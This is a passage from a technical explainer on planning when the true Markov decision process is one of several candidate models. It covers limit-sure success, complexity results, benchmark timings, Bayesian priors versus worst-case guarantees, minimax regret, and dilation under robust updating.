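The same bound holds in model 2 by symmetry. It falls below 1% when n exceeds 18 × ln 100 ≈ 82.9, so 83 draws are enough. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 41 more draws, so 125 draws are enough for an error of 0.1% and 249 for one in a million. The bound is loose, since an exact calculation with the binomial distribution puts the error below 1% after 47 draws.

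With the full deck of 53 cards, the agent needs many more draws because it has to distinguish a card that appears twice in 53 draws on average from 51 others that appear once. A sharper bound of the same kind guarantees an error below 1% after about 2,600 draws, whereas identifying the missing card takes 230 draws on average.

No policy can bring the error to zero. Any sequence of draws that is possible in one model is also possible in every other. If some sequence leads the agent to name type 1 in model 1, the same sequence can occur in model 2, where that answer is wrong. An agent that never answers also loses. The game is therefore limit-sure but not almost-sure.

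This policy also depends on the probabilities in a way that the policy for the missing card does not. If clumsy shuffling made the rarer type come up in more than half the draws, the majority guess would usually be wrong, and drawing more cards would make an error more likely.

### Learning inside a loop

In the card games the agent can sample as often as it likes, but in other problems it can gather statistics only if it can keep returning to an informative action without risk. An end-component is a part of an MDP where this is possible. It consists of states and actions that let the agent stay among those states forever and reach any of them from any other.

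With several candidate models, the agent needs a part of the problem that is an end-component in all of them, which Chatterjee and colleagues call a common end-component. A common end-component is distinguishing if some transition inside it has different probabilities in different models. In one of their examples, the agent moves between two states, q₁ and q₂. If it takes action c in q₁, it stays there with probability 2/3 in model 1 and 1/3 in model 2, and otherwise moves to q₂. Taking c in q₂ returns it to q₁. The agent can also leave q₂ by two other actions, one of which leads to the goal in model 1 and a dead end in model 2, while the other does the reverse.

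This is the two-type deck in another form. The agent plays c until it has enough samples from q₁, guesses the model from the frequencies, and then leaves q₂ by the action that suits its guess. If the probabilities of the informative transition differ by η between two models, Raskin and Sankur show that the following number of samples keeps the error below ε:

N = 2 ln(1/ε) / η²

For η = 1/3 and ε = 0.01, this again gives 83. The number grows quickly as the models become more similar, reaching about 92,000 for η = 0.01. The number of steps is larger still if the agent takes a long time to return to the informative state after each sample.

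With more than two models, an informative transition may only split them into groups. Suppose its probability is 2/3 in models 1 and 2 and 1/3 in model 3. The agent can then learn by sampling, with a small chance of error, whether the true model is in {1, 2} or is model 3. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that limit-sure success is possible from such an end-component exactly when it is possible for each group separately, so the algorithm can recurse again on smaller sets of models. There are at most n − 1 splits in a row, so an agent can keep its total error below ε by allowing each guess an error of ε/(n − 1).

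If every transition in a common end-component has the same probability in all the models, the agent learns nothing about which model it is in by staying there. It has to leave unless it can meet its goal there in all the models.

### Learning from a failure to escape

An agent can also learn from a loop that exists in only one of the models. Suppose that in state s, action a reaches the goal with probability 1/2 in model 1 but always stays in s in model 2. Action b now reaches the goal in model 2 but leads to a dead end in model 1. This is a simplified version of another example from Chatterjee and colleagues.

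The agent should play action a several times and switch to b if it is still in s. In model 1, the agent fails to leave s seven times in a row with probability 1/128, in which case b leads to the dead end. In model 2, the agent always stays in s when it plays a, then reaches the goal when it switches to b. Seven attempts therefore guarantee a success probability above 99% in both models, and more attempts bring this guarantee as close to 1 as the agent wants.

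Staying in s is possible in both models, so it never removes model 1 from K. The agent learns from still being in s after repeating a many times, because in model 1 it would almost certainly have left by then. The method in the previous section does not cover this case, because state s with action a is not an end-component in model 1, where repeating a eventually takes the agent out of s.

The order of the attempts matters. Playing a first is safe because it does no harm if model 2 is true, but playing b first would lose at once in model 1. With many models, the planner has to work out the order in which the agent can test and discard them. Under the criterion of Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent can test model i next if it has a strategy that succeeds with probability 1 in model i and never leaves the states from which limit-sure success is possible in all the other models. If the agent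 has not succeeded after long enough, it drops model i and continues with the rest. They prove that, once the distinguishing end-components have been dealt with, limit-sure success is possible exactly when the agent can almost surely reach a state from which it can test some model in this way.

### How hard the problems are

Raskin and Sankur showed that almost-sure and limit-sure success can be decided in polynomial time for two models. Chatterjee and colleagues extended this to any fixed number of models. If the number of models is part of the input, both problems are PSPACE-complete (among the hardest in PSPACE), like classical planning. These results also cover parity goals, which concern runs that never end. A parity goal gives each state a number, and a run succeeds if the smallest number it visits infinitely often is even. Such a goal can require, for example, returning to a charging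 station again and again.

Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that the almost-sure problem is hard by turning logical formulas into MEMDPs. One of their examples is the statement that for every x there is a y such that both "x or y" and "not x or not y" are true. Chance sets x to true or false, and then the agent sets y. Each of the two clauses has its own candidate model, in which the agent reaches the goal if and only if that clause is true. The agent does not know which model it is in, so it has to satisfy both clauses by giving y the opposite value to x. Rintanen's proof for conformant planning uses a similar device.

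Deterministic policies are sufficient for both almost-sure and limit-sure success. Randomisation can improve the guarantee only when the best guarantee is below 1, as with the fair coin in the a/b example, but it can also replace memory. Raskin and Sankur give a problem with two models where an agent that looks only at the current state succeeds almost surely by choosing at random, while no deterministic memoryless policy does. Deciding whether some memoryless policy succeeds almost surely is NP-complete, according to van der Vegt and colleagues.

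The memory requirement can be exponential. Van der Vegt and colleagues construct a problem with n pairs of models. In the first half, the agent watches n random events, each of which rules out one model from one pair. In the second half, it has n guesses to name the true model. Exactly n models remain, so it has to use one guess on each. It must therefore remember which model remains in every pair, and there are 2ⁿ possibilities. With 20 pairs, a winning policy needs more than a million memory states, although the problem has only about 80 ordinary states.

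Exponential memory is always enough for almost-sure success, and for limit-sure success at any given error level, but optimal policies for lower success probabilities may need infinite memory. Suppose each draw from the two-type deck may end the sampling and force the agent to guess. The agent does best to track exactly how far one type leads the other, but this lead can grow without limit, so no finite memory can always hold it. Raskin and Sankur prove this for a similar example and show that finite memory can come arbitrarily close to the best result.

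### The contrast with partial observation

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is a more general model in which the agent sees only part of the state and the hidden part can change at any time. The difference matters a great deal for computation:

| Question | MEMDP, fixed number of models | MEMDP, any number of models | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach a goal almost surely? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |
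| Can it reach a goal limit-surely? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Can it meet a parity goal almost surely? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

The POMDP entries in the first two rows come from Chatterjee and colleagues, and the third row's comes from the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024). Raskin's survey lists almost-sure reachability as undecidable for POMDPs, but it is listed as EXP-complete both by Chatterjee and colleagues and by van der Vegt and colleagues.

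Van der Vegt and colleagues attribute the gap in the first row to K never growing. In a POMDP, the set of possible hidden states can grow again after an observation has reduced it. If the dealer could secretly swap the missing card for another between draws, a card the agent had already seen might now be missing, and the agent could never finish its list.

Van der Vegt and colleagues treat MEMDPs as a special case of POMDPs. They convert an MEMDP into a POMDP by making the true model's index a hidden part of the state and drawing it at random at the start. Chatterjee and colleagues object that in an MEMDP an adversary chooses the model, which a POMDP cannot express. They point out that deterministic policies are always sufficient in POMDPs but not in MEMDPs.

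If every model has positive weight, a policy that succeeds with probability 1 on average must succeed with probability 1 in each model. Drawing the model at random therefore changes nothing for almost-sure success, though the result does depend on the weights for guarantees below 1.

Other work combines the two kinds of uncertainty by considering several candidate POMDPs, one of which is true. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) develops algorithms that compute robust policies for this case without assuming a prior. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) studies when results for easier classes of POMDP also hold for sets of POMDPs from those classes. It combines the candidates into a single POMDP that draws one of them at random before the agent starts, and examines how the class behaves under such mixtures.

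### Running times

Van der Vegt and colleagues also wrote PaGE, a program that looks for almost-sure policies. It treats the problem as a game on the pairs (s, K), in which an opponent picks the model that determines each step's outcome. A policy that wins this game succeeds in every model. But the opponent can change models between steps, so PaGE may miss a policy when the problem contains loops, as in the example where the agent alternates between a and b.

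PaGE builds the game piece by piece. At each stage it solves the explored part twice, first treating all unexplored pairs as lost to find which pairs are certainly winning, then treating them as won to find which are certainly losing. A policy that works for a set of models also works for every subset of it, so PaGE can apply each result to pairs it has never explored.

The tests compared PaGE with two programs for POMDPs. One tracks the agent's probabilities for the hidden state, and the other uses a logic solver to search for small policies. Each program had 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory. In the grid problem, the agent has to avoid a hole in an unknown place, which it can sense from one square away. In the road problem, it has to cross the path of a car whose starting position it does not know. In the ghost problem, it has to catch a ghost that answers each of the agent's moves with a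 fixed but unknown move of its own. The last problem is the one that requires exponential memory. The table gives some of the running times in seconds:

| Problem | Models | States | PaGE, small K first | PaGE, large K first | Probability tracking | Logic solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 39 | 152 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 12.6 | 121.3 |
| Grid | 199 | 474 | 6.4 | out of memory | out of memory | out of time |
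| Road | 20 | 1,200 | 0.4 | 0.5 | out of memory | 3.9 |
| Road | 99 | 4,000 | 5.9 | 6.1 | out of time | out of time |
| Ghost | 256 | 14,641 | 82.5 | 65.3 | 16.2 | out of time |
| Exponential memory | 20 | 43 | 131.4 | 197.6 | 217.6 | out of time |
| Exponential memory | 24 | 51 | out of time | out of memory | out of memory | out of time |

PaGE was faster on most problems, but probability tracking was about four times as fast on the largest ghost problem. The order in which PaGE explored the pairs sometimes determined whether it finished. With 199 possible holes, it finished in 6.4 seconds when it explored the smallest sets of models first, but ran out of memory when it started with the largest.

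Some tests had no solution, and the program had to show that. PaGE did so in about 40 seconds for a version of Mastermind with 81 possible codes and one guess too few, while probability tracking ran out of memory. The logic solver can find policies but cannot show that none exists.

The number of models is a poor predictor of how hard a problem is. PaGE handled 256 models and 14,641 states in the ghost problem, but failed with 24 models and 51 states in the exponential-memory problem. Van der Vegt and colleagues found that the running time depended mainly on how many pairs the program had to explore. In the exponential-memory problem, the number of pairs grows quickly because every sequence of random events leaves the agent with a different K.

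## The card game with a prior

Bordais and Raskin use a card game to compare an agent that has a prior with one that wants a guarantee. The agent draws from one of two decks and wins by naming the more common type of card in it. In deck 1, two thirds of the cards are of type 1, and in deck 2, two thirds are of type 2. Knowing which deck is more likely matters when the agent has only a few draws, but an agent that can draw as often as it likes doesn't need to know this.

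### Updating on a card

Suppose the agent gives deck 1 a prior probability of 1/4 and deck 2 a prior probability of 3/4, then draws a card of type 2. The overall probability of that draw is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 7/12, and deck 2 contributes 6/12 of it. The posterior of deck 2 is therefore 6/7, and that of deck 1 is 1/7. Had the agent drawn a card of type 1 instead, the overall probability would be 1/4 × 2/3 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 5/12, with deck 2 contributing 3/12. The posterior would then be 2/5 for deck 1 and 3/5 for deck 2, so deck 2 would still be more likely.

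The arithmetic is easier with odds. The prior odds of deck 1 against deck 2 are 1 to 3. Each card of type 1 doubles the odds and each card of type 2 halves them, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The agent therefore names type 1 only if that type leads by at least two cards. If it had given deck 1 a prior probability of 1/1000, it would need a lead of ten.

### One draw, then a guess

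The agent now draws exactly one card before it has to guess. It has four deterministic policies. The prior probability of deck 1 is b.

| Policy | Deck 1 | Deck 2 | Worst case | Average, b = 1/4 | Average, b = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess type 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Always guess type 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Guess the type drawn | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Guess the other type | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

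The best average for a given prior is

max(b, 1 − b, 2/3)

At b = 1/4 the Bayesian agent always guesses type 2. It updates correctly on the card it sees, but neither card changes its guess. It scores 3/4 on average and 0 if the deck is deck 1. If a dealer picks deck 2 three times out of four and the game is repeated many times, this is the right policy, and it wins on average one more game in twelve than guessing the type drawn. But an agent that plays only once, with a prior it made up, also gets this policy, so its guess doesn't depend on the only evidence it has.

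Guessing the type drawn scores 2/3 in both decks. No policy can guarantee more, because the best average score under the prior b = 1/2 is 2/3, and a policy's worst-case score can't exceed its average.

### The worst prior sets the guarantee

The best average max(b, 1 − b, 2/3) is lowest when b lies between 1/3 and 2/3, where it equals 2/3. That is also the best guarantee. Bordais and Raskin's theorem, which the first section mentioned, is that this always happens:

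sup_π minᵢ pᵢ(π) = inf_μ sup_π Σᵢ μ(i) pᵢ(π)

The left side is the universal value and the right side is the lowest prior value. "Sup" and "inf" stand for the highest and lowest values that one can reach or approach.

One half of the theorem holds because a minimum never exceeds an average. For the other half, Bordais and Raskin first let the agent pick a whole policy at random before the game starts. The agent's worst score over the models then equals its worst average over all priors, because an average is lowest when all the weight is on the worst model. The problem is now a game against nature, in which the agent picks a mixture of policies and nature picks a prior. Because there are finitely many models, a generalisation of von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, and the value of the game is the same whichever side commits first. If nature commits first, the agent faces a fixed prior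 and gains nothing from mixing, so the value is the lowest prior value. If the agent commits first, the value is the best guarantee of any mixture. The last step replaces the mixture with a single policy that randomises as it goes along and matches the mixture's success probability in each model.

With two models, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its scores in deck 1 and deck 2. Since the agent can mix policies, the points it can reach form a convex shape, here the quadrilateral with corners (1, 0), (2/3, 2/3), (0, 1) and (1/3, 1/3). No point in the shape has both coordinates above 2/3, so a straight line separates the shape from the region where both coordinates exceed 2/3. The coefficients of that line, scaled to add up to 1, form a prior under which no policy averages more than 2/3.

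This game has many least favourable priors, because (2/3, 2/3) is a corner of the shape and many lines touch the shape only there. Bordais and Raskin also consider two decks that are not mirror images. Deck 1 now has three cards of type 1 and two of type 2, and deck 2 has one of type 1 and three of type 2. Guessing the type drawn scores 3/5 in deck 1 and 3/4 in deck 2. The best average is

max(b, 1 − b, 3b/5 + 3(1 − b)/4)

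and it is lowest at b = 15/23, where it is also 15/23, or about 0.652. Bordais and Raskin give 2/3 for the value and 5/6 for the prior, but these can't be right, since under a prior of 5/6 an agent that always guesses type 1 already averages 5/6.

The policy that guarantees a 15/23 chance of winning has to randomise. After a card of type 1, it guesses type 1. After a card of type 2, it guesses type 1 with probability 3/23 and type 2 otherwise. It wins with probability 3/5 + 2/5 × 3/23 = 15/23 in deck 1 and 3/4 × 20/23 = 15/23 in deck 2.

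A Bayesian with the least favourable prior would not necessarily find this policy. At b = 15/23, always guessing type 1 and guessing the type drawn both average 15/23, so the Bayesian has no reason to prefer one to the other or to mix them. The first policy guarantees 0 and the second guarantees 3/5. The least favourable prior gives the value of the best guarantee, but one must still work out which of the tied policies, or which mixture of them, achieves it.

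### Where the prior stops mattering

As the previous section noted, a prior that gives every model some weight makes no difference to almost-sure success, and the same is true of limit-sure success. Suppose a policy fails with probability f on average under the prior, and the smallest weight the prior gives any model is d. Then the policy fails with probability at most f/d in each model, because a higher failure probability in any one model would push the average above f. So if policies can bring f as close to 0 as we like, they can do the same for the failure probability in every model.

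The bound weakens quickly once the average probability of success falls below 1. If the smallest prior weight is 1/4, a policy that fails 1% of the time on average fails at most 4% of the time in either deck. If the smallest weight is 1/1000, a policy that fails 0.1% of the time on average may fail every time in the unlikely deck.

More evidence brings the two treatments together. The table compares the Bayesian agent with prior b = 1/4 and the agent that guesses the majority type, which has the best guarantee for an odd number of draws:

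| Draws | Bayesian, deck 1 | Bayesian, deck 2 | Bayesian, average | Majority guess, either deck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.296 | 0.963 | 0.796 | 0.741 |
| 15 | 0.797 | 0.969 | 0.926 | 0.912 |

After one draw, the Bayesian never wins with deck 1. After fifteen draws, it wins about 80% of the time with that deck, and its advantage on average has shrunk from 0.083 to 0.014. The choice between a prior and a guarantee therefore matters most when the agent must commit early, or when the models are so similar that evidence accumulates slowly.

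### Dropping unlikely models

In larger problems, nobody can list all the policies, and the posterior can take infinitely many values. Bordais and Raskin's algorithm approximates the prior value by dropping models that have become unlikely.

This is safe because similar priors have similar values. If we move a weight of w from one model to another, the prior's value changes by at most w. An agent that drops a model with a posterior of 0.001 and gives its weight to another model therefore misjudges the value by at most 0.001.

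The algorithm also needs some model to become unlikely. Only informative transitions, those whose probability differs among the remaining models, change the posterior. Bordais and Raskin prove that after enough of them, some model's posterior has almost certainly fallen below any threshold chosen in advance. In the card game with deck 1, two thirds of the draws halve the odds of deck 2 and one third double them, so on average those odds halve every three draws. Going from even odds to 1 in 1,000 typically takes about 30 draws. The general proof is harder because the agent's next action can depend on what it has seen, so the steps are not independent. Bordais and Raskin therefore had to adapt Hoeffding's inequality.

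The algorithm works recursively, like the one that tracks the consistent set K, and starts with a limit on the number of informative transitions:

- If only one model is left, it solves an ordinary MDP.
- If some model's posterior is below the threshold, or the agent has used up the limit, it drops the least likely model and starts again with a fresh limit.
- Otherwise, it calls itself for the state and posterior that follow each informative transition. If the answer is a value of v, it replaces the transition with one that leads to a win with probability v and to a loss with probability 1 − v. It then solves what remains as an ordinary MDP.

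The memory this needs is polynomial if the problem's probabilities are written in unary, where the number n takes n symbols, and exponential if they are written in binary.

By the infimum theorem, this algorithm can also be used to approximate the universal value. A computer can run it on a fine grid of priors and keep the lowest result, because nearby priors have similar values. This takes at most polynomial memory for unary probabilities and at most exponential memory otherwise. The earlier method of Chatterjee and colleagues took doubly exponential memory. With two models, the prior value has a single valley as b goes from 0 to 1, so a method like binary search finds the bottom with few evaluations. Even then, no algorithm can approximate either value in polynomial time unless P = NP. Raskin lists as an open problem whether any algorithm can compute either value exactly, even when the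 goal is just to reach a certain state.

For POMDPs in general, no algorithm can approximate the value of such open-ended goals to any desired precision. The algorithm for candidate models works because an agent that has identified the true model never becomes unsure of it again. Bordais and Raskin show that their method extends to every POMDP in which an agent that is certain of the hidden state always remains certain of it, although the conversion can make the problem exponentially larger.

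### A model in which every policy fails

If one model makes every policy fail, all policies tie under the worst-case rule, as the first section showed. In the card game, this model could be a third deck whose dealer declares every guess wrong. The least favourable prior puts all its weight on this deck. If a Bayesian gives it a probability of 0.1, every policy's average falls by a tenth and the ranking stays the same.

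Deleting models in which no policy can succeed doesn't help with a model in which success is possible but very unlikely. Suppose that in deck 3 both types are equally common, a guess of type 1 wins with probability 0.01, and a guess of type 2 always loses. The policy with the best guarantee now always guesses type 1 after drawing type 1, and guesses type 2 only 1.5% of the time after drawing type 2. Compared with guessing the type drawn, this raises the score in deck 3 from 0.005 to 0.010 but lowers the score in deck 2 from 0.667 to 0.010.

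Minimax regret is the usual reply. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, follow this rule, which picks the policy whose largest regret, or shortfall against the best policy for a model, is smallest. In deck 3 the best achievable score is 0.01, so no policy can have a regret above 0.01 there, and the deck has no influence on the choice:

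| Policy | Deck 1 | Deck 2 | Deck 3 | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess type 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 1 |
| Always guess type 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guess the type drawn | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.333 |
| Best guarantee | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

Regret has a similar problem with models that are hard to tell apart. Suppose the agent first finds itself at a green table or a red one. At the green table it plays the one-draw game with deck 1 or deck 2. At the red table it has to say whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails, without any evidence. There are four candidate models, one for each deck and one for each side of the coin. At the red table the best policy for each model scores 1, but no policy can do better than a regret of 1/2 in both. If the agent guesses the coin at random, its regrets are:

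| Policy at the green table | Deck 1 | Deck 2 | Heads | Tails | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the type drawn | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Guess at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The rule ranks these policies equally, even though the first is better with both decks and no worse with the coin. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls this problem regret stagnation and studies it in agents that train on the levels where their regret is highest. If an agent has high regret on some levels and cannot reduce it, training may concentrate on those levels, and the agent may stop improving on others where it still could. The worst-case score also fails to separate the two policies in the example, since it is 1/2 for both. A planner can break such ties by rejecting a policy if another does at least as well in every model and better in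 at least one.

Another drawback is that regret depends on which policies are available. Suppose an agent must choose one of two policies without randomising. Policy x scores 0.6 in model 1 and 0.5 in model 2, and policy y scores 0.4 and 0.8. The worst regret is 0.3 for x and 0.2 for y, so the agent picks y. Now add a policy z that scores 1 in model 1 and 0 in model 2. The worst regret becomes 0.4 for x, 0.6 for y and 0.8 for z. The agent therefore switches from y to x, although it doesn't choose z and the scores of x and y haven't changed.

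Minimax regret can also be hard to compute. Lutz and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives an efficient exact method for the case where the uncertainties are independent of one another. They are not independent when the model is fixed but unknown, because what happens in one state is evidence about what will happen in the others.

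Lutz and colleagues mainly study planners who find out the true model just before they act, but can prepare only a few policies in advance. A rescue team, for example, might be able to practise two plans but not twenty. In the paper's tests, adding a second policy reduced the worst regret more than adding any later one, often to nearly zero.

### How far to trust the prior

In the one-draw game, a small change in the prior can completely change the Bayesian's policy. When b falls from 0.34 to 0.33, the best policy switches from guessing the type drawn to always guessing type 2. The best average score hardly changes, but the score in deck 1 drops from 2/3 to 0.

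How much this matters depends on what the prior represents. If b is an estimate of how often the dealer uses deck 1, a small error barely lowers the agent's win rate. An agent that believes b is 0.33 when it is 0.35 always guesses type 2 and wins 65% of its games instead of 66.7%. If b is actually 0.9, the same agent wins 10% of its games instead of 90%.

Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, expect priors over models to be inaccurate, because they come from past cases or an expert's rough judgement. They add that when there is a single true model, effectively any prior is wrong, because the true distribution puts all its weight on that model. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a Bayesian prior describes what the agent knows, and an agent that can't tell which model is true isn't mistaken to spread the weight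 over several. Still, a plan's high average result under the prior doesn't guarantee a good result under the true model.

### A set of priors

Sharma and colleagues also consider the worst-case rule too conservative, because it ignores how believable each model is. They propose a compromise in which the agent has a prior, but an adversary may change it within limits. The agent then picks the policy with the best average under the worst permitted change.

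In the one-draw game, suppose the prior is b = 1/4 and the adversary may multiply the weight of each deck by at most c, as long as the weights still add up to 1. This limit corresponds to conditional value at risk, a risk measure from finance. The adversary can raise b to c/4, which lowers the average of always guessing type 2 to 1 − c/4. Guessing the type drawn averages 2/3 whatever the adversary does. The agent therefore always guesses type 2 if c is below 4/3 and guesses the type drawn if c is above that. With c = 1, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. With c = 4 or more, the adversary can put all the weight on either deck, so the agent follows the worst-case rule.

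The limit also deals with the hopeless deck. Suppose the prior gives decks 1 and 2 a probability of 0.45 each and the cheating dealer 0.1, and c is 2. The adversary can then raise the cheat's probability to at most 0.2, so guessing the type drawn still averages at least 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53. Either constant guess can fall to 0, so the rule again distinguishes between the policies. But someone has to choose c, and nothing in the game determines it. A planner who can't defend a prior may find it just as hard to defend a limit on how wrong the prior could be.

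For larger problems, Sharma and colleagues treat this as a game between the agent and the adversary. Their program simulates the game repeatedly, and each side adjusts its strategy towards the best reply to the other's average strategy so far. One version of the program provably converges to an optimal policy. The other is faster and performed similarly in their tests, but has no such proof.

### Candidate models with hidden states

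So far the agent has always seen the current state. In a multi-environment POMDP, the candidate models are POMDPs, so the agent may see only part of the state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* gives the example of protecting an endangered bird. Experts disagree about how well controlling feral cats works at different population levels, and about how reliably an observer can tell whether the population is high or low.

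Bovy, Probine and colleagues turn this into a problem with a set of priors. They make the true model's index part of the hidden state, as in the earlier encoding, and let nature choose any distribution over the models as the prior.

Their method solves two linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints. List the deterministic policies and write down each policy's score in every model. The first program finds nature's prior:

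minimise v such that every policy averages at most v under the prior

The second finds the agent's mixture of policies:

maximise v such that the mixture scores at least v in every model

The two programs have the same optimal v by the minimax theorem. For the decks with five and four cards, the first program returns the prior 15/23 on deck 1. The second returns a mixture of two policies, always guessing type 1 (with probability 3/23) and guessing the type drawn (with probability 20/23). The least favourable prior alone does not determine this mixture.

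Larger problems have too many policies to list, so Bovy and colleagues adapt a standard POMDP method that searches from one starting distribution and narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound on its value. After each search, the adapted method computes the worst prior for the policies found so far and starts the next search from there. It stops when the two bounds are nearly equal at the worst prior.

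They tested it on RockSample, in which a robot on a grid earns 10 for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for sampling a bad one. It can check a rock from a distance with a sensor that is less reliable the further away the rock is. The robot knows how many rocks are good but not which, and each possibility is a candidate model. Rewards count for less the later they come. The table compares the guarantee of the robust policy with the rewards of an agent that knows the true model and of one that plans for the wrong model:

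| Grid | Good rocks | Models | True model known | Robust guarantee | Wrong model assumed | Time to solve each model separately | Time for robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 | 16.31 to 17.65 | 15.55 | −1.35 to −0.84 | 20 s | 42 s |
| 3 × 3 | 1 of 4 | 4 | 17.17 to 18.07 | 14.37 | −1.35 to −0.45 | 44 s | 2,841 s |
| 3 × 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 | 23.75 to 26.22 | 22.56 | 5.70 to 9.07 | 164 s | 891 s |
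| 6 × 6 | 1 of 2 | 2 | 14.78 to 16.01 | 14.09 | −2.04 to −1.51 | 403 s | 1,008 s |

The robust policy does a little worse than a policy that uses the true model, and far better than one that commits to a wrong model. However, the comparison omits the most interesting alternative, a Bayesian agent that gives all the models equal weight. That agent would also check the rocks before sampling them, so these results are evidence against ignoring uncertainty rather than against using a prior.

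Bovy and colleagues warn that the worst case depends on the scale of the rewards. An expert who writes down much larger numbers than the others can distort the choice of policy, so the experts have to agree on a scale first. Success probabilities don't have this problem, because they always lie between 0 and 1.

Brice and colleagues study the same kind of problem with a deadline. They prove that computing the best guarantee is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single POMDP with a deadline, so by this measure adding candidate models doesn't make the problem harder. For practical use, they wrote a program that works backwards from the deadline. At each step it keeps a list of the score combinations that policies can achieve, one score per model, and deletes any combination that another matches or beats in every model. In the one-draw game, this deletes the policy of guessing the other type and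 keeps the remaining three.

Their program was much faster than Bovy and colleagues' program on most of the problems they report. On a robot navigation problem with two candidate models and a deadline of two steps, it took 0.02 seconds, compared with 304 seconds for the older program. It solved a RockSample problem with 35 models, 574 states and a deadline of five steps in 13 minutes, while the older program did not finish within an hour. The deadline affected the running time more than the number of models or states did, and the program could handle deadlines of at most seven steps.

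## When an observation makes a robust agent decide worse

In the card game, the robust agent fixes its whole policy before the first draw. It could instead wait for an observation, update on it, and then choose what to do. A Bayesian can use either method, because both lead to the same actions. If an agent applies the worst-case rule to a set of models, the two methods can lead to different actions, and the agent that waits may do worse in every model it considers possible.

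### A worthless signal

Grünwald and Halpern give an example in which an agent sees X and then predicts Y, where X and Y can each be 0 or 1. The agent knows that Y = 1 has probability 2/3 but doesn't know how X relates to Y, so its set contains every joint distribution of X and Y that gives Y = 1 that probability.

Before it sees X, the agent's best rule is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be. This rule errs with probability 1/3 under every distribution in the set. No rule guarantees a lower error probability, because X and Y may be independent, in which case X does not help predict Y.

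Suppose the agent now sees X = 0 and conditions every distribution on it. In one distribution, X is 0 exactly when Y is 0, so the probability of Y = 1 becomes 0. In another, X is 0 exactly when Y is 1, so that probability becomes 1. Other distributions give every value in between. The agent has apparently lost all knowledge of Y, and under the worst-case rule it now predicts by tossing a fair coin. The same happens if it sees X = 1.

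An agent that replans in this way errs with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3 under every distribution in the set. Before looking at X, it can foresee that it will change its plan whatever it sees. This is called time inconsistency, because the rule that is minimax optimal before the observation is no longer minimax optimal after it.

Ignoring X would solve the problem here, but not in general. Grünwald and Halpern show this with a version of the Monty Hall problem. One of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses which door to open when both other doors hide goats. Always switching wins with probability 2/3, however the host chooses.

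Suppose switching has a small cost. A contestant who ignores which door the host opened sees no advantage in any other door, stays with door 1 to avoid the cost, and wins with probability 1/3. A contestant who conditions on the opened door concludes that the car is behind door 1 with some probability between 0 and 1/2. Under the worst-case rule, this contestant switches about half the time and wins with probability about 1/2. The plan made in advance wins with probability 2/3.

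### Dilation

Dilation occurs when an agent's range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the agent observes. Grünwald and Halpern illustrate it with an example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. It might always match the first, or always differ from it. Before the first toss, the probability that the second shows heads is 1/2. Let t be the probability of heads on the second toss if the first shows heads. If the first shows tails, the probability of heads on the second must be 1 − t, because the two cases average 1/2. Since t can be anything from 0 to 1, seeing the first toss land either way widens the agent's range for heads on the second from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

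Grünwald and Halpern consider such dilation reasonable in itself, because the agent does not know t, but it does harm when combined with the worst-case rule. Suppose the agent owns a ticket that pays $1 if the second toss shows heads. Before the first toss, the ticket has an expected value of 50 cents for every t. After the first toss, whichever side comes up, its worst-case value is zero, so the agent would sell it for one cent. To justify both sales, the agent has to assume that t is 0 after heads and 1 after tails. These assumptions cannot both be true, but an agent that looks at each case separately does not notice the contradiction.

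*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) proves that conditioning cannot have the opposite effect, narrowing an event's probability range for every outcome, if the observation has finitely many possible outcomes. Under the distribution that gives the event its lowest probability, the event's conditional probabilities average out to that value, so at least one of them is no higher. The paper therefore looks for other update rules that do narrow the range. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares ordinary conditioning with two such alternatives, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule.

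### Replanning in the card game

The deck with two types of card has the same problem, because no draw removes a model from the consistent set K. If the agent has drawn 60 cards of type 1 and 23 of type 2, that sequence is 2³⁷ (about 137 billion) times as likely with deck 1 as with deck 2.

If an agent must guess now and replans against everything in K, it faces the same choice as in the a/b example, so it tosses a coin and wins with probability 1/2. An agent that decided in advance to draw 83 cards and guess the majority type wins more than 99% of the time with either deck.

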